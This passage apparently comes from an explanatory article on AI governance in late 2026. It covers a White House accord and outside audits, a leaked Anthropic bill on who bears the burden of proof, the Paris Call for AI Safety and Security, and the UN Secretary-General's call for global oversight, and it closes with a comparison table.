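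Companies will therefore have to choose their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own policies, but not yet whether it meets a common minimum standard. Even so, the accord revives the idea of outside audits, which California dropped when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

The accord's name is misleading. On the day of the signing, an executive order directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI. But American officials now use almost the same word for ordinary software that a British committee uses for systems it wants to ban, which is likely to make an international agreement harder to draft.

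A proposal from Anthropic would place the burden of proof on the government rather than on developers. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

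One argument for involving a court is that an official who could ban a product on suspicion might use that power to punish a company or favour its rival, whereas a judge would require reasons. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a danger that may appear suddenly with the next model. Much of the evidence would also belong to the company. Anthropic had recently cut much of the evidence from METR's November study, as Byrne reminded Burnham. A government with no better access could lose in court even if it was right about the danger.

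The draft would also override some state laws, which reopens the question of which level of government should make the rules. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If the final version displaced California's SB 53, that law's duties and the annual review of its definitions could both disappear. Congress would then need its own review clause.

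### Paris and the United Nations

International bodies are asking whether each country can manage AI risks by itself. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

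On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

| Initiative | Foundational question | Does it bind anyone? | Does it provide for its own review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Can developers vouch for their own safety? | No; the commitments are voluntary | None reported |
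| Anthropic's draft bill | Who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous, and may states set their own rules? | Only if Congress passes it | None reported |
| Paris Call | Can countries and companies manage serious risks separately? | No | None reported, and it sets no deadlines |
| UN Secretary-General's request | Should a global framework with independent oversight govern AI risks? | No | None reported; the one-year target is for developing a framework |

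A year is very little time, given that the EU needed more than three to pass the AI Act even though its members already shared a parliament and court. Guterres's deadline also falls during the UK's G20 presidency, when Burnham wants his compact and Byrne's committee wants a convention. These efforts could support one another or produce overlapping texts that each government signs selectively.

Incident reporting is the most likely subject of an early agreement. The Paris Call's signatories have already promised to share alerts, Burnham made prompt reporting one of his four principles, and the EU's advisers recommend it. A government can accept incident reporting without deciding how dangerous AI is, for the same reason Casper and colleagues gave for adopting process rules early. Common limits on risk would be much harder to negotiate, because governments would first have to agree which capabilities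 are intolerable and who decides whether a model has them.
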